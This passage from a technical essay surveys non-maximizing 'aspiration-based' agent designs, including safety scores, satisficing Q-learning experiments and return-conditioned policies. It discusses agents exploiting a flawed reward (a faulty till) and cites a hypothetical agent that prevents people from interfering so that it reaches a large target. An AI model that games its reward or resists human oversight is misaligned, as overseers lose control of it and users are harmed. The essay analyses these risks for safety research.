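K(s′) is the average of K(s′, a′) over the agent's choices in s′, and is 0 at the end. The agent doesn't yet know how likely it is to take the action, so it uses an estimate p̂, such as 1/(d + 2) for d metrics. With one metric, if people walk 80 per cent of the time, take the bus 15 per cent and stay at home 5 per cent, the first term is about −0.9 for walking, 0.8 for the bus and 1.9 for staying. An action that people never take, such as tricking the faulty till, has an infinite score, and so does a harmless action that nobody has thought of. The default policy also offers little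 guidance in situations that people have not met.

### Combining several scores

No single score covers every kind of harm, so a designer will probably want several. Suppose four actions have the following scores, each scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Action | Disorder | Change | Average | Limited trade-off, ρ = −1 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
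| B | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, selects A. It lets a very good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, without limit. Heitzig suggests borrowing a function from economics that limits such trade-offs:

C(s, a) = 1 − [Σᵢ bᵢ · (1 − Cᵢ(s, a))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

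The Cᵢ are the separate scores, and the weights bᵢ are positive and add up to 1. With ρ = 1, the formula gives the weighted average of the scores. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the worst score, which allows no trade-off between scores. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, C is the best action in the table, and D has the worst possible score because it fails completely on one criterion.

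The agent can also filter the actions by keeping those whose first score lies within the lowest tenth of the range, then applying a second score to what remains, and so on. If it filters by disorder first, it keeps A and B and then prefers B for its lower change score. If it filters by change first, it keeps only D, which is the worst action for disorder. The designer therefore has to put the most important criterion first. The cutoff also depends on the worst action available, so adding one very bad action can let moderately bad ones pass.

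Heitzig and Dima et al. both propose that the agent make its final choice at random, weighted by score, using a softmin or Boltzmann policy. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β · C(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the score counts. With β = 0 every action is equally likely, and with a very large β the agent almost always takes the action with the lowest score. In the one-metric planner, the agent draws each of its two candidates independently in this way.

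If the designer doesn't know which β is suitable, Heitzig suggests setting it to a fixed number η divided by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which makes the best action exp(η) times as likely as the worst. This is convenient but risky. Suppose three actions score 0, 0.1 and 1, where lower is better, and the best is to be ten times as likely as the worst. An agent that drew its action directly from this distribution would take the worst one about 5 per cent of the time. Over twenty such decisions, the chance of taking it at least once is about 66 per cent. If the worst action would be disastrous, the designer needs to filter it out first.

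### Why not simply take the safest action?

A safety score is only a proxy. If designers leave something out, an agent that minimizes the score will exploit the omission, just as a maximizer exploits a flawed reward. Heitzig himself warns against the "optimization trap" of strictly minimizing a combined score, even a carefully built one. SEA is a small example, since he introduced it to keep the agent moderate, but it made the agent harvest at the maximum rate for two days.

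The wider project's ban on maximizing is somewhat narrower. In SatisfIA's *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, it covers functions of the world's state or history, but not necessarily functions of the agent's own policy, such as the policy's entropy. By that standard, an agent could minimize its divergence from a default policy, but not the distance between the start and end states.

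Minimizing a score would also use up the freedom that the target leaves. Late in an episode, only one action may keep the target exactly where it is, so a strict rule on SDA would leave no room for a safety criterion. Such a rule would remove randomness too, which many of the project's members regard as a safeguard. Dima and colleagues explain that this is because an action chosen at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

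I find this only partly convincing because it assumes that harmful actions are rare among those that meet the target. Heitzig himself thinks that unsafe ways to reach a goal may be too common for plain random choice to avoid, so he wants explicit criteria. Softening a score limits the damage from its errors but also limits the protection it gives, and no one has worked out how to set β so that the agent gains more than it loses.

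The reply to the proxy objection is that generic criteria are easier to specify than a reward. SatisfIA's members assume that some useful criteria have little to do with concrete human values, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings, how novel its behaviour is, or how drastically it could alter the world. These depend mainly on the structure of the environment, so nobody has to write down what people want. This is plausible, but it has limits. In the room with the light switches, the number of possible outcomes is easy to compute because it ignores whether any of them matter.

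### Does a modest target still lead to power?

A more serious worry is that most ways of meeting a target involve gaining power first. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue this by counting cases. In their version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. A maximizer dies only if death is worth 10, which is true in two of the six possible orders, and stays alive in the other four.

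A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings, here by swapping the values of outcomes, can make it choose from a larger set of outcomes instead of a smaller one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set can be turned into n settings that lead to the larger one, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. Staying alive and keeping control usually give an agent access to the larger set. The rule doesn't have to maximize anything. Turner argues that the result also covers satisficers and agents that rate plans by how close their expected utility comes to a threshold, so an aspiring agent isn't exempt just because it doesn't maximize.

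Heitzig replies that the argument seems to assume that the agent picks uniformly at random among the policies that meet its goal, whereas he would select among them by explicit safety criteria. He is wrong about the assumption, because the count also applies to the maximizer in Pac-Man, which chooses nothing at random. But selecting by safety criteria can work, because a criterion that depends on the structure of the environment stays the same when someone swaps the values of the outcomes.

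A criterion that favours safer actions helps more when the target leaves more freedom. Suppose there are four outcomes, one of which is that the agent switches itself off, and k of the four give the total the household asked for. Averaged over every way of assigning the totals to the outcomes, an agent that picks at random among the k suitable outcomes switches itself off a quarter of the time, whatever k is. An agent with a criterion that favours switching off does so whenever that outcome is on target, which is k/4 of the time. With k = 3 this is three quarters of the time, but with k = 1 it is a quarter, the same as picking at random.

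Turner lists a built-in bias towards harmless outcomes, such as a bias towards imitating people, as a way to avoid the theorems' conclusions. The penalty for departing from a default policy is also such a bias. In the extreme case, the decision rule selects the same outcome whatever its settings are. Turner and Tadepalli call this rule stubborn. Their theorem doesn't apply to it, but nobody could give an agent with this rule a task, so a useful agent has to be retargetable to some degree.

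Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the counting shows much. An agent acts on the values it has, and it is not clear why the number of swapped versions should predict its behaviour. He also imagines replacing the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would then send the agent to Dreamland. If defenders of the argument accept this, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. They can instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike, but then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

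This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the theorem does not show that a particular aspiring agent will leave people in control. An agent with a large target, such as several trillion paperclips, might still conclude that the surest way to reach it is to prevent people from interfering. Heitzig replies that such a system should refuse any task that conflicts with other people's goals, and that for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. That seems sensible, but the secondary criteria would then matter less, because the jury would provide much of the safety.

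Heitzig regards measures of the agent's own power as one of the most important classes of criteria, and names computation as the main difficulty, since counting every reachable state may be infeasible. His later work looks at people's power instead. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power in state s as

log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

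where V(s, g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g if they pursue it. Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has three bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth none. Demolishing the market would lower the household's power, so this measure avoids the perverse incentive of the disordering potential. But Heitzig and Potham make it the agent's main objective and have the agent maximize it softly, with more weight on better actions, which is a considerable step away from a target.

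### Untested outside toy worlds

There is almost no evidence that any of these criteria makes an agent safer. Nothing can go wrong in the fourteen-apple task, so it can show that a score produces odd schedules but not that a score prevents harm. Dima and colleagues report no experiment with their safety criteria. In spring 2024 SatisfIA was running simulations in simple test environments and described itself as still exploring, with no clear conclusions. Heitzig promised a follow-up post introducing such environments and later posts on farsighted criteria. The series index, SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, lists five posts, and none of their titles mentions either subject.

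A useful first test would place agents in an environment with a known harmful shortcut, such as the faulty till, and have them pursue the same target with and without each criterion. The designer could count how often each agent takes the shortcut. The test should also include a harm the criterion's author didn't have in mind, since the main objection to these scores is that they will miss some harms.

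## Learning to hit a target by trial and error

The planners described so far need to know the transition probabilities. A newcomer to the town doesn't know that the bus arrives in time on ⅔ of trips, and can only find out by taking it. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas 2023), from a bachelor's internship supervised by Heitzig, adapts Q-learning, a standard method for this situation, to aim at a target instead of the maximum. The results were promising in the simplest test and unstable in the harder ones.

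### Aiming a fixed share of the way up

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each action, the agent moves the estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the value of the best action in the next state:

y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [y − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the market is worth 6 apples to a maximizer, the estimate for the bus is 3, and α is 0.1. A late bus gives y = 0 and lowers the estimate to 2.7, while a punctual bus gives y = 6 and raises it to 3.3. The agent doesn't need to know the probability of a late bus, because it experiences late buses as often as they happen. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, so it keeps learning about the other actions.

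Dumas's first change replaces the maximum with a point that lies a fixed share λ of the way from the worst action value to the best:

E(s) = minₐ Q(s, a) + λ · [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)]

y = r + γ · E(s′)

In each state the agent takes an action whose value equals E(s). If no action has that value, it randomizes between the nearest action above and the nearest below so that their values average to E(s). With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes the return.

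According to Dumas, another intern proved that the table converges for every λ. The report doesn't include the proof, but the main reason is that each update brings any two tables closer together. If two tables differ by at most x in every entry, their minima and maxima also differ by at most x, and so does any fixed mixture of minimum and maximum. Discounting then shrinks this bound by the factor γ, so repeated updates draw all tables towards the same one. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the same property.

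λ alone doesn't determine the return. In Dumas's example, the agent can stop with nothing or go on to a second state, where it can collect 20 or nothing. It goes on with probability λ and then collects 20λ on average, so its expected return is 20λ². Aiming halfway, with λ = 0.5, therefore yields 5 on average instead of 10. If the agent had to pass ten such choices in a row, even λ = 0.9 would yield only about 7.

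The relation is linear when actions affect only the reward and not the next state. Otherwise, a builder would have to find the right λ by trial. The return never falls as λ rises, so ten rounds of bisection would narrow λ to about a thousandth of its starting range. But each round requires a complete training run, and noisy results would make the search less reliable.

A fixed share also works badly when the reward has a flaw, because a larger exploit raises the target. In the market with the faulty till, the possible receipts are 3, 6 and 300 apples. Even with a λ of 0.1, the agent aims for 3 + 0.1 · 297 = 32.7 apples and uses the till on about 9 per cent of its visits. Dumas acknowledges that an agent with λ below 1 may still be close enough to maximizing to exploit its reward.

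### Rescaling with three learned values

To aim at a particular return, the agent has to pass a target along from state to state. Dumas's agent does this by rescaling, as the planner did, but it has to learn the values it needs. Besides Q, it keeps two further tables, Q↓ and Q↑, with the following learning targets:

y↓ = r + γ · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

y↑ = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Q↑(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s, takes the most valuable action in the next state, and then acts as usual. Q↓(s, a) is the same estimate with the least valuable action in the next state. These limits are narrower than the planner's L and H, which assume the agent minimizes or maximizes its return to the end. The agent cannot calculate Q↑ and Q↓ from Q, because it would have to average over next states whose probabilities it doesn't know.

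After taking action a, the agent calculates the relative position and the next target:

λ = [Q(s, a) − Q↓(s, a)] / [Q↑(s, a) − Q↓(s, a)]

E(s′) = minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + λ · [maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

It then updates Q towards r + γ · E(s′). If the values are exact, the average return equals the original target, by the same argument as for the planner.

Dumas adds a smoothing parameter μ and replaces λ in the update of Q with (1 − μ) · λ + μ · λ₀, where λ₀ is the relative position of the previous target. With μ = 0, there is no smoothing. Smoothing is meant to stop the agent from swinging between very low and very high targets.

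When μ is 0, these formulas can leave a wrong estimate uncorrected. Suppose the agent already knows that one pack is three apples and two packs are six, and has correctly learned Q↓ = 2 and Q↑ = 4 for the bus. If the table's value for taking the bus is 2.5, λ is ¼, the market target is 3.75, and the update averages ⅔ · 3.75 = 2.5. If the table's value is 3.5, λ is ¾, the market target is 5.25, and the update averages 3.5. In both cases, the value stays the same on average. This does no harm between 2 and 4, because the agent can achieve any average in that range. But if the table's value is 1, λ is −½ and the market target is 1.5, so the update averages 1 again, although the agent has to buy at least one pack and really averages 2. Dumas's algorithm, as written, doesn't clip λ to the range from 0 to 1, so an estimate that starts too low can stay too low even after the agent has learned Q↓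 and Q↑ correctly.

Low estimates matter because the agent takes the action with the highest value whenever every action value is below the target. An agent that underestimates its action values will therefore maximize even when the target is an ordinary return.

### Mixing in the hard update

In Dumas's bandit experiments, low estimates made the algorithm too pessimistic about what it could reach. Suppose an agent has a target of five apples over ten rounds, and in each round it chooses between a stall that gives one apple and a stall that gives nothing. Early in training, it ranks the stalls correctly but estimates every value at nearly zero. It picks the better stall and derives its next target from that stall's estimate, so from the second round on it aims for almost nothing.

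Dumas's fix adds the gap E(s) − Q(s, a) to the next target, which causes the opposite error. The target now stays near five in every round, whatever the agent collects, so the agent always takes the better stall and ends with ten apples.

The hard update, which subtracts the reward actually received from the target, works here despite the wrong estimates. After five apples the remaining target is zero, and the agent switches to the empty stall. To compare the two approaches, Dumas introduced a parameter ρ that mixes them. Without discounting, the rule is

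E(s′) = E(s) − (1 − ρ) · r − ρ · [Q(s, a) − R(s′)]

where R(s′) is the rescaled target from the previous formulas. With ρ = 0 this is the hard update. With ρ = 1 it equals rescaling on average, because the agent chooses its actions so that the gap between E(s) and Q(s, a) averages to zero.

The hard update can miss the target on average even when the model is known, so choosing ρ means choosing between a rule that is correct when the values are exact and one that tolerates inexact values.

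### Two value functions instead of three

Near the end of the internship, Dumas tried a simpler design. The agent first learns two value functions, Q⁻ and Q⁺, for example with the fixed-share rule and two settings λ⁻ < λ⁺. Each also gives a state value, V⁻ or V⁺. For a target E, the value of an action is E clipped to the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a). The agent randomizes among actions so that these clipped values average to E, and passes the target on to the next state by rescaling between V⁻ and V⁺. This is the planner's procedure with learned intervals, and the two learned functions serve the same purpose as the reference policies of Dima and colleagues.

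For example, with λ⁻ = 0.1 and λ⁺ = 0.9, the market's interval is 3.3 to 5.7 and the bus's is 2.2 to 3.8. A target of 2.5 is 0.3/1.6, or about 19 per cent, of the way up the bus's interval. The same position in the market's interval is 3.3 + 0.19 · 2.4 ≈ 3.75, which matches the planner's result with the full interval.

The builder can change the target without retraining the agent, which the version with three tables doesn't allow. Each function also has only one set of correct values, because its λ stays fixed, so the self-confirming updates disappear. The method doesn't specify how the agent chooses among suitable actions, so the builder can add a secondary criterion. The two functions don't have to come from the fixed-share rule, and another rule is probably better when the market has a faulty till.

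### What the experiments found

Dumas tested versions in which a neural network replaces each table. The rewards were scaled so that the best policy returns 1. For each setting, he trained ten agents and evaluated each one 100 times.

| Test | Reward | Return under the fixed-share rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bandit | Each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise, for a set number of rounds | Rises linearly with λ |
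| Boat Racing | 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, −1 for any other move | Rises roughly with λ² |
| Empty grid | 1 minus up to 0.9 for the time used if the agent reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | Roughly with λ², but noisy, with a drop at λ = 1 |

The results confirm that λ cannot serve as a target, except in the bandit, where an agent's choices don't affect its next state. The drop at λ = 1 is a reason for caution about the third test, because the method is an ordinary maximizer at that setting. Dumas found ordinary Q-learning with a network unstable there too, and he had no time to tune it. Poor results in the empty grid are therefore weak evidence about aiming at targets in general.

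For the version with three learned functions, he measured how far the average return was from the target:

error = √[Σᵢ (Gᵢ − Eᵢ)² / n]

Here Eᵢ is one of n = 10 targets and Gᵢ is the average return of agents trained for that target. The error is 0 for a perfect agent. If the ten targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, an agent that always returns 0.5 has an error of 0.32, and one that always maximizes has an error of 0.59. An agent therefore needs an error well below 0.32 to show that it responds to its target.

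Small values of ρ, close to the hard update, were needed for a low error, while μ had no clear effect. Rescaling was unstable because wrong estimates early in training led to poor choices. As the agent explored less, it settled into these choices and kept missing its target.

The version with two functions gives the best evidence about the cause. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in Boat Racing, the policies of both functions had stopped changing, but the estimated values were still too low, and rescaling did worse than the hard update. After a million steps, the hard update's results were the same and rescaling had caught up. The extra training improved the values but not the policies, so the low values had probably held rescaling back.

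In the empty grid, the version with two functions still did poorly. Dumas suggests that the lower function mostly learns to stay in the top left corner and the upper one to head for the exit, so in many states at least one of them gives unreliable estimates. He proposes training both further on the states that the final agent visits, but he didn't test this. The reward also arrives only at the end of an episode, so the hard update has no earlier rewards to correct a mistake with.

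Dumas took up the subject because agents exploit flawed rewards, but the experiments tested only whether the return matched the target, not whether a modest target keeps an agent from exploiting a flawed reward.

### Why a target needs accurate values

A maximizer only needs its estimates to rank the actions correctly. If every estimate in its table is half the true value, the best action still has the highest estimate, so the agent still chooses optimally. An aspiring agent uses the estimates themselves to set its action probabilities, so their accuracy matters as well as their order.

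If all values in the apple task are halved, the agent estimates that walking leads to between 1.5 and 3 apples, and that the two choices at the market are worth 1.5 and 3. When the household asks for 2.5 apples, walking keeps the target unchanged, so the agent may walk. At the market, it buys two packs with probability (2.5 − 1.5)/1.5 = ⅔. It brings home 3 + ⅔ · 3 = 5 apples on average, twice what the household asked for. The hard update would not have helped, because the agent receives no apples before its last decision.

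Random errors also distort the values. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate is on average 0.56σ too high and the lower one 0.56σ too low. An agent that relies on both will overestimate how wide its range of reachable returns is. Ordinary Q-learning has only the overestimation problem, for which researchers have developed many remedies. *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025), for example, first trains several small networks with a "satisficing" objective that limits how fast their values grow. A larger network then learns from them and continues with a standard maximizing method. Satisficing is used here to train a better maximizer, so its success wouldn't show that an agent can hit a target. Dumas makes a similar point about a 2004 algorithm by Goodrich and Quigley, which has no target return and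 considers an action only if its estimated gain exceeds its estimated cost.

### Why the project turned to planning

Difficulties like these led Heitzig to turn from learning to planning, where he adapted existing algorithms. SatisfIA's members say these worked much better. The project now assumes a good model of the world and leaves learning for later. Its members also want the rule that picks actions to be hard-coded, which rules out a single trained network that does everything. Dumas's agents partly meet this condition because only their values are learned, but wrong values can still make a sound rule act as a maximizer.

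This order of work makes sense for studying decision rules, but it postpones the problem that Dumas ran into. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the expected totals of its reference policies with expected SARSA, a method related to Q-learning that averages the values of the actions a policy might take instead of using the value of the best one. That should be easier than learning three interdependent functions, because each reference policy is fixed. They mention preliminary experiments with one metric that suggest this is viable, but give no figures. The agent would also have to learn transition probabilities for some of their safety criteria.

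The project has published no gridworld results since 2024 on its site, in its code's documentation or in its series of posts. PIK's site lists gridworlds as test environments but reports no results from them. SatisfIA's code repository contains a planning agent for small grids that rescales its target and weighs criteria such as variance and the agent's power, measured as the squared width of the interval of feasible totals. The documentation gives a command for running the agent, but no results. Dima and colleagues ran their simulations on random decision trees, not gridworlds. Dumas's code is also public, as *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* notes, and uses Stable Baselines3, a widely used collection of learning algorithms, so others could repeat the 2023 experiments with longer training.

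### How to test such an agent

The main test plots delivered return against requested return. A perfect agent's results lie on the diagonal. The requests should cover the whole feasible range, because an agent can do well in the middle and fail at the ends. In the apple task, a builder could ask for 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 6 apples. In a larger task, the builder can estimate the ends of the range by training one ordinary agent to maximize return and another to minimize it in a simulator.

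The plot should also include a request outside the range, such as seven apples. Dumas's agents maximize when given such a request, and a builder who wants to avoid that has to make the agent refuse it.

During the test, the agent should neither explore nor learn. The number of test episodes needed depends on how much the totals vary. If the agent takes the bus with a target of 2.5, its totals have a variance of 4.25, so the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.2 apples. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 1,700 episodes.

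The plot should show how much returns vary between single episodes, which Dumas's figures show as a shaded band around the average, and between separately trained agents. If the target is 0.5 and five agents return 0.2 while five return 0.8, their average matches the target, but every agent misses it by 0.3. The builder should therefore plot each agent's average as its own point and calculate each agent's error before averaging the errors.

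| Pattern on the plot | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Flat line | The agent ignores its target |
| Steeper than the diagonal, then flat at the maximum | Estimated values are too low |
| Shallower than the diagonal | Estimated values are too high |
| Average on the diagonal, trained agents far apart | Unstable training |
| Average on the diagonal, single episodes at the extremes | The agent mixes extreme policies |

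A single lottery between extreme policies would produce the last pattern, which is easy to miss because the average return matches the target. The builder should also count how often the agent uses known exploits such as the faulty till.

Before plotting anything, the builder can compare the agent's estimated returns with the returns it gets. If the agent estimates 2.5 apples for taking the bus but averages 4, it needs more training or a different learning method. Dumas's agents would have failed this check after 100,000 steps, even though their policies had already stopped changing. Training should therefore continue until the estimates stop changing and match the measured returns.

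## Training a policy to obey a commanded return

Dumas's agents needed accurate values before they could aim at a return, but a return-conditioned policy does not need values. A builder takes a log of past episodes, labels each action with the return that followed it, and trains a network to predict the action from the state and that return. The builder then enters the return the household wants, called the commanded return, and the network produces the actions that went with such a return in the log. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers.

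Poor episodes are useful here because a trip that brought home three apples shows exactly how to get three, even though it is a bad example of how to get six.

### What the trained network computes

Suppose a household has logged 100 trips to the market with the walk, the bus and the packs of three apples.

| First action | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
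| Walk | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Bus | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Training makes the logged actions as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | s, g) over the log, where g is the return that followed action a in state s. Forty trips brought home six apples each, and thirty of those trips were on foot. If the network walks with probability p when the command is six, these trips add −30 log p − 10 log(1 − p) to the sum, which is smallest at p = ¾. A network with unlimited capacity therefore reproduces the shares in each column. It walks ¾ of the time for a command of six and ¼ of the time for a command of three, and it always takes the bus for a command of zero.

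Bayes' rule gives the same shares in a more informative form, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*:

π(a | s, g) = π⁰(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

π⁰ is the policy that produced the log, P(g | s, a) is the probability that its return from s is g if it starts with action a, and P(g | s) is the same probability averaged over its actions. For walking with a command of six, the formula gives 0.4 · 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.75. The network thus copies the habits in the log, reweighted by how likely each action was to yield the commanded return. If every action was equally likely to yield it, the habits stay as they were.

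An action that never occurs in the log has probability zero for every command. The formula gives no answer for a return that never occurs in the log, such as nine apples. A real network still outputs an action because it generalizes from similar examples. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training doesn't constrain what the network does when the commanded return is far above the logged returns.

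The command can also be a condition, such as "at least three apples". Forty walks and forty bus trips in the log met this condition, so the network walks half the time, compared with 40 per cent in the log. P(g | s, a) is then the probability that an episode meets the condition. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) trains language-model agents this way. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the method as a conservative way to improve a policy, and says it changes the policy too little when the agent's actions have little influence on success.

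The formula describes what happened in the log, which can differ from what the agent will achieve. With a command of three, the agent takes the bus ¾ of the time and averages only 2.25 apples, because the late buses are all in the column for zero.

### The main designs

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The name refers to swapping the roles of actions and returns, so that the policy takes as input the return that Q-learning would predict. The stretch between any two moments in an episode is an example of how to earn the reward it contained in that many steps. One episode of 1,000 steps therefore yields about half a million examples.

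*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working procedure for an agent that collects its own data.

1. The agent plays some episodes at random and stores them.
2. It trains the network on the stored episodes. Each example consists of a state, the reward from there to the end, the number of steps left, and the action that followed.
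3. It selects the stored episodes with the highest returns and calculates their mean M and standard deviation S. The next commands ask for a return drawn evenly between M and M + S, within the average length of those episodes.
4. It plays new episodes with these commands. After each action, it subtracts the reward from the desired return and one from the desired number of steps.
5. It stores the new episodes, keeps only the best ones, and goes back to step 2.

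If the best episodes have an average return of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, the next commanded return is between 200 and 220. Appending the command to the state gave very inconsistent results, so Srivastava and colleagues let it multiply signals inside the network, which makes the command more likely to affect the output.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a similar method at about the same time and also found that multiplying worked better. Their network can take either the return or the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than average from that state. Commanding an advantage gave better results on their test tasks, but it requires a learned value function and sets how much better than usual to act instead of a total return to reach. Their algorithm also draws the desired return once per episode and does not subtract the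 rewards received along the way, although the network is trained on the returns still to come.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the agent's own data collection and trained on a fixed log. Their network is a transformer, the type used in large language models, which predicts the next item of a sequence. Each step of an episode becomes three items, or tokens: the return-to-go (the reward from that step to the end), the state and the action. In the earlier market with a corner stall and a farm stall, a trip that grabbed two apples and then took a bag of two becomes

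4, corner stall, grab, 2, farm stall, bag

To get eight apples, the user sets the first token to 8. The network outputs the grab action, the agent receives two apples, and the next token is 6, which leads the agent to the crate. Subtracting the reward from the token is the hard update from the sections on planning and learning.

Chen, Lu and colleagues gave the network the last 30 steps in most of the Atari video games they tested. With only the current step, its score in Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They suspect that the history lets the network identify which of the many policies in the log it is continuing.

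Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tested which parts of these designs matter by replacing the transformer with a plain network of two hidden layers. The network receives only the current state and the average reward per step still to be earned. On logs from simulated walking robots, it averaged 55 points out of 100, compared with 57 for Decision Transformer. This shows that the sequence isn't essential to the method. It doesn't contradict the Pong result, because the simulated robot's state contains more of what the agent needs than a few video frames do.

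Network size, regularization (measures against memorizing the log) and the form of the command mattered more. In a task where a robot arm does several kitchen jobs, commanding a return scored 1, while commanding the desired end state scored 54. Most usefully for an auditor, settings with nearly the same prediction error on held-out data differed by a factor of up to 1.4 in the return they earned, so a network that predicts the logged actions well may still act badly.

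### Asking for less than the maximum

Although these networks can take any return as a command, their builders mostly used them to maximize.

| Design | Command | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down reinforcement learning | Return and number of steps | At or above the average of the best episodes |
| Reward-conditioned policies | Return or advantage | One standard deviation above a mean that tracks the highest values seen |
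| Decision Transformer | Return-to-go | For instance, an expert's return |
| RvS | Average reward per step, or an end state | The value that performed best in tuning |

In Kumar and colleagues' derivation, the maximizing happens in the choice of which return to command. They look for the distribution of episodes that has the highest expected return within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the logged distribution. The solution multiplies the probability of each episode by exp(g/κ), where g is its return and κ depends on the permitted divergence. Episodes with the same return are multiplied by the same factor, so high returns become more frequent but the mix of episodes for each return stays the same. In the household's log, the returns 0, 3 and 6 have shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. With κ = 3 these become 4.7, 25.6 and 69.7 per cent. A user who wants three apples can keep the trained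 network and command a return of three instead of drawing commands from this distribution.

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) uses a Decision Transformer to control traffic lights for emergency vehicles. A dispatcher can command a high return to get long green corridors, or a low return to limit the disruption to other traffic.

A builder who wants reliable moderate behaviour should also change the training, by keeping episodes from the whole range of returns and giving the agent commands across that range. Srivastava and colleagues warn that keeping only the best episodes can make an agent unreliable for low-return commands, because the network saw low-return episodes only early in training.

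The command can also set a lower limit on the return, which is what a satisficer needs. Schmidhuber's version adds an input that means "more than this", and trains it by labelling an episode with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the return it earned. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) trains agents on commands that specify how the return should compare with a given number, in a bandit and in a pole-balancing task.

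Moderate commands have a further advantage if the log records sensible behaviour. If the environment is deterministic and the logged choices depended only on the state, the network reproduces the logged episodes that earned the commanded return, in their logged proportions. Of all policies that always earn that return, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log, −log P(g). The divergence is 0.9 for a return that 40 per cent of the trips earned, and 6.9 for one that a single trip in a thousand earned. A very high command therefore takes the agent further from what people usually do. If one logged trip used the faulty till and has a receipt for 300 apples, commanding the highest logged return makes the agent repeat that trip, while a command of three gives it no weight. But the agent won't necessarily earn three apples in the safest way, because the network copies any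 harmful behaviour in the logged trips that earned three.

### Compared with learning values

The main argument for this approach is that the return labels stay fixed during training. Each label is the sum of rewards in the log, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the network is. Q-learning instead updates each estimate towards other estimates, so errors can spread, especially with a neural network and data from a different policy. The labels also need no discounting, so a command can specify an actual total, such as five apples.

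Learning from a log worsens Q-learning's overestimation, because the log contains nothing to correct the estimates for untried actions. Conservative Q-learning, a standard remedy, lowers the estimates for actions missing from the log. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer needs no such correction because it never optimizes a learned value. They tested both methods on a simulated hopping robot, using a log that mixed mediocre and expert episodes. Both did well with ordinary rewards, with Decision Transformer scoring 108 points and conservative Q-learning 111. When the whole reward arrived at the end of the episode, Decision Transformer still scored 107, but conservative Q-learning fell to 9.

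Value-based learning is better than return-conditioned learning at stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes. Suppose everyone in a log who walked to the market bought one pack of apples, and everyone who took the bus and arrived in time bought two packs, or six apples. Q-learning learns that reaching the market is worth six apples and that walking always gets there, so it walks and buys two packs. The return-conditioned network commanded to get six apples takes the bus, because no logged walk ended with six. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned learning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

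They also construct a task without chance events in which finding the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) logged episodes, where H is the number of steps, or ten billion episodes for twenty steps. Q-learning only needs examples of each transition. The trained policy favours the better action only for commanded returns that the logging policy almost never earned, and favours the worse action for lower ones. This is not a mistake if the user wants one of those lower returns, because the agent can still earn it after the worse action. Moderate requests therefore avoid part of the method's data requirement, but only if the log contains enough episodes with such returns.

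An auditor also loses the planner's calculation of which totals are feasible. The planner can reject a request for any other total, whereas this network produces actions for any number. This network is also the kind of single trained network that SatisfIA's members rule out.

### Later versions

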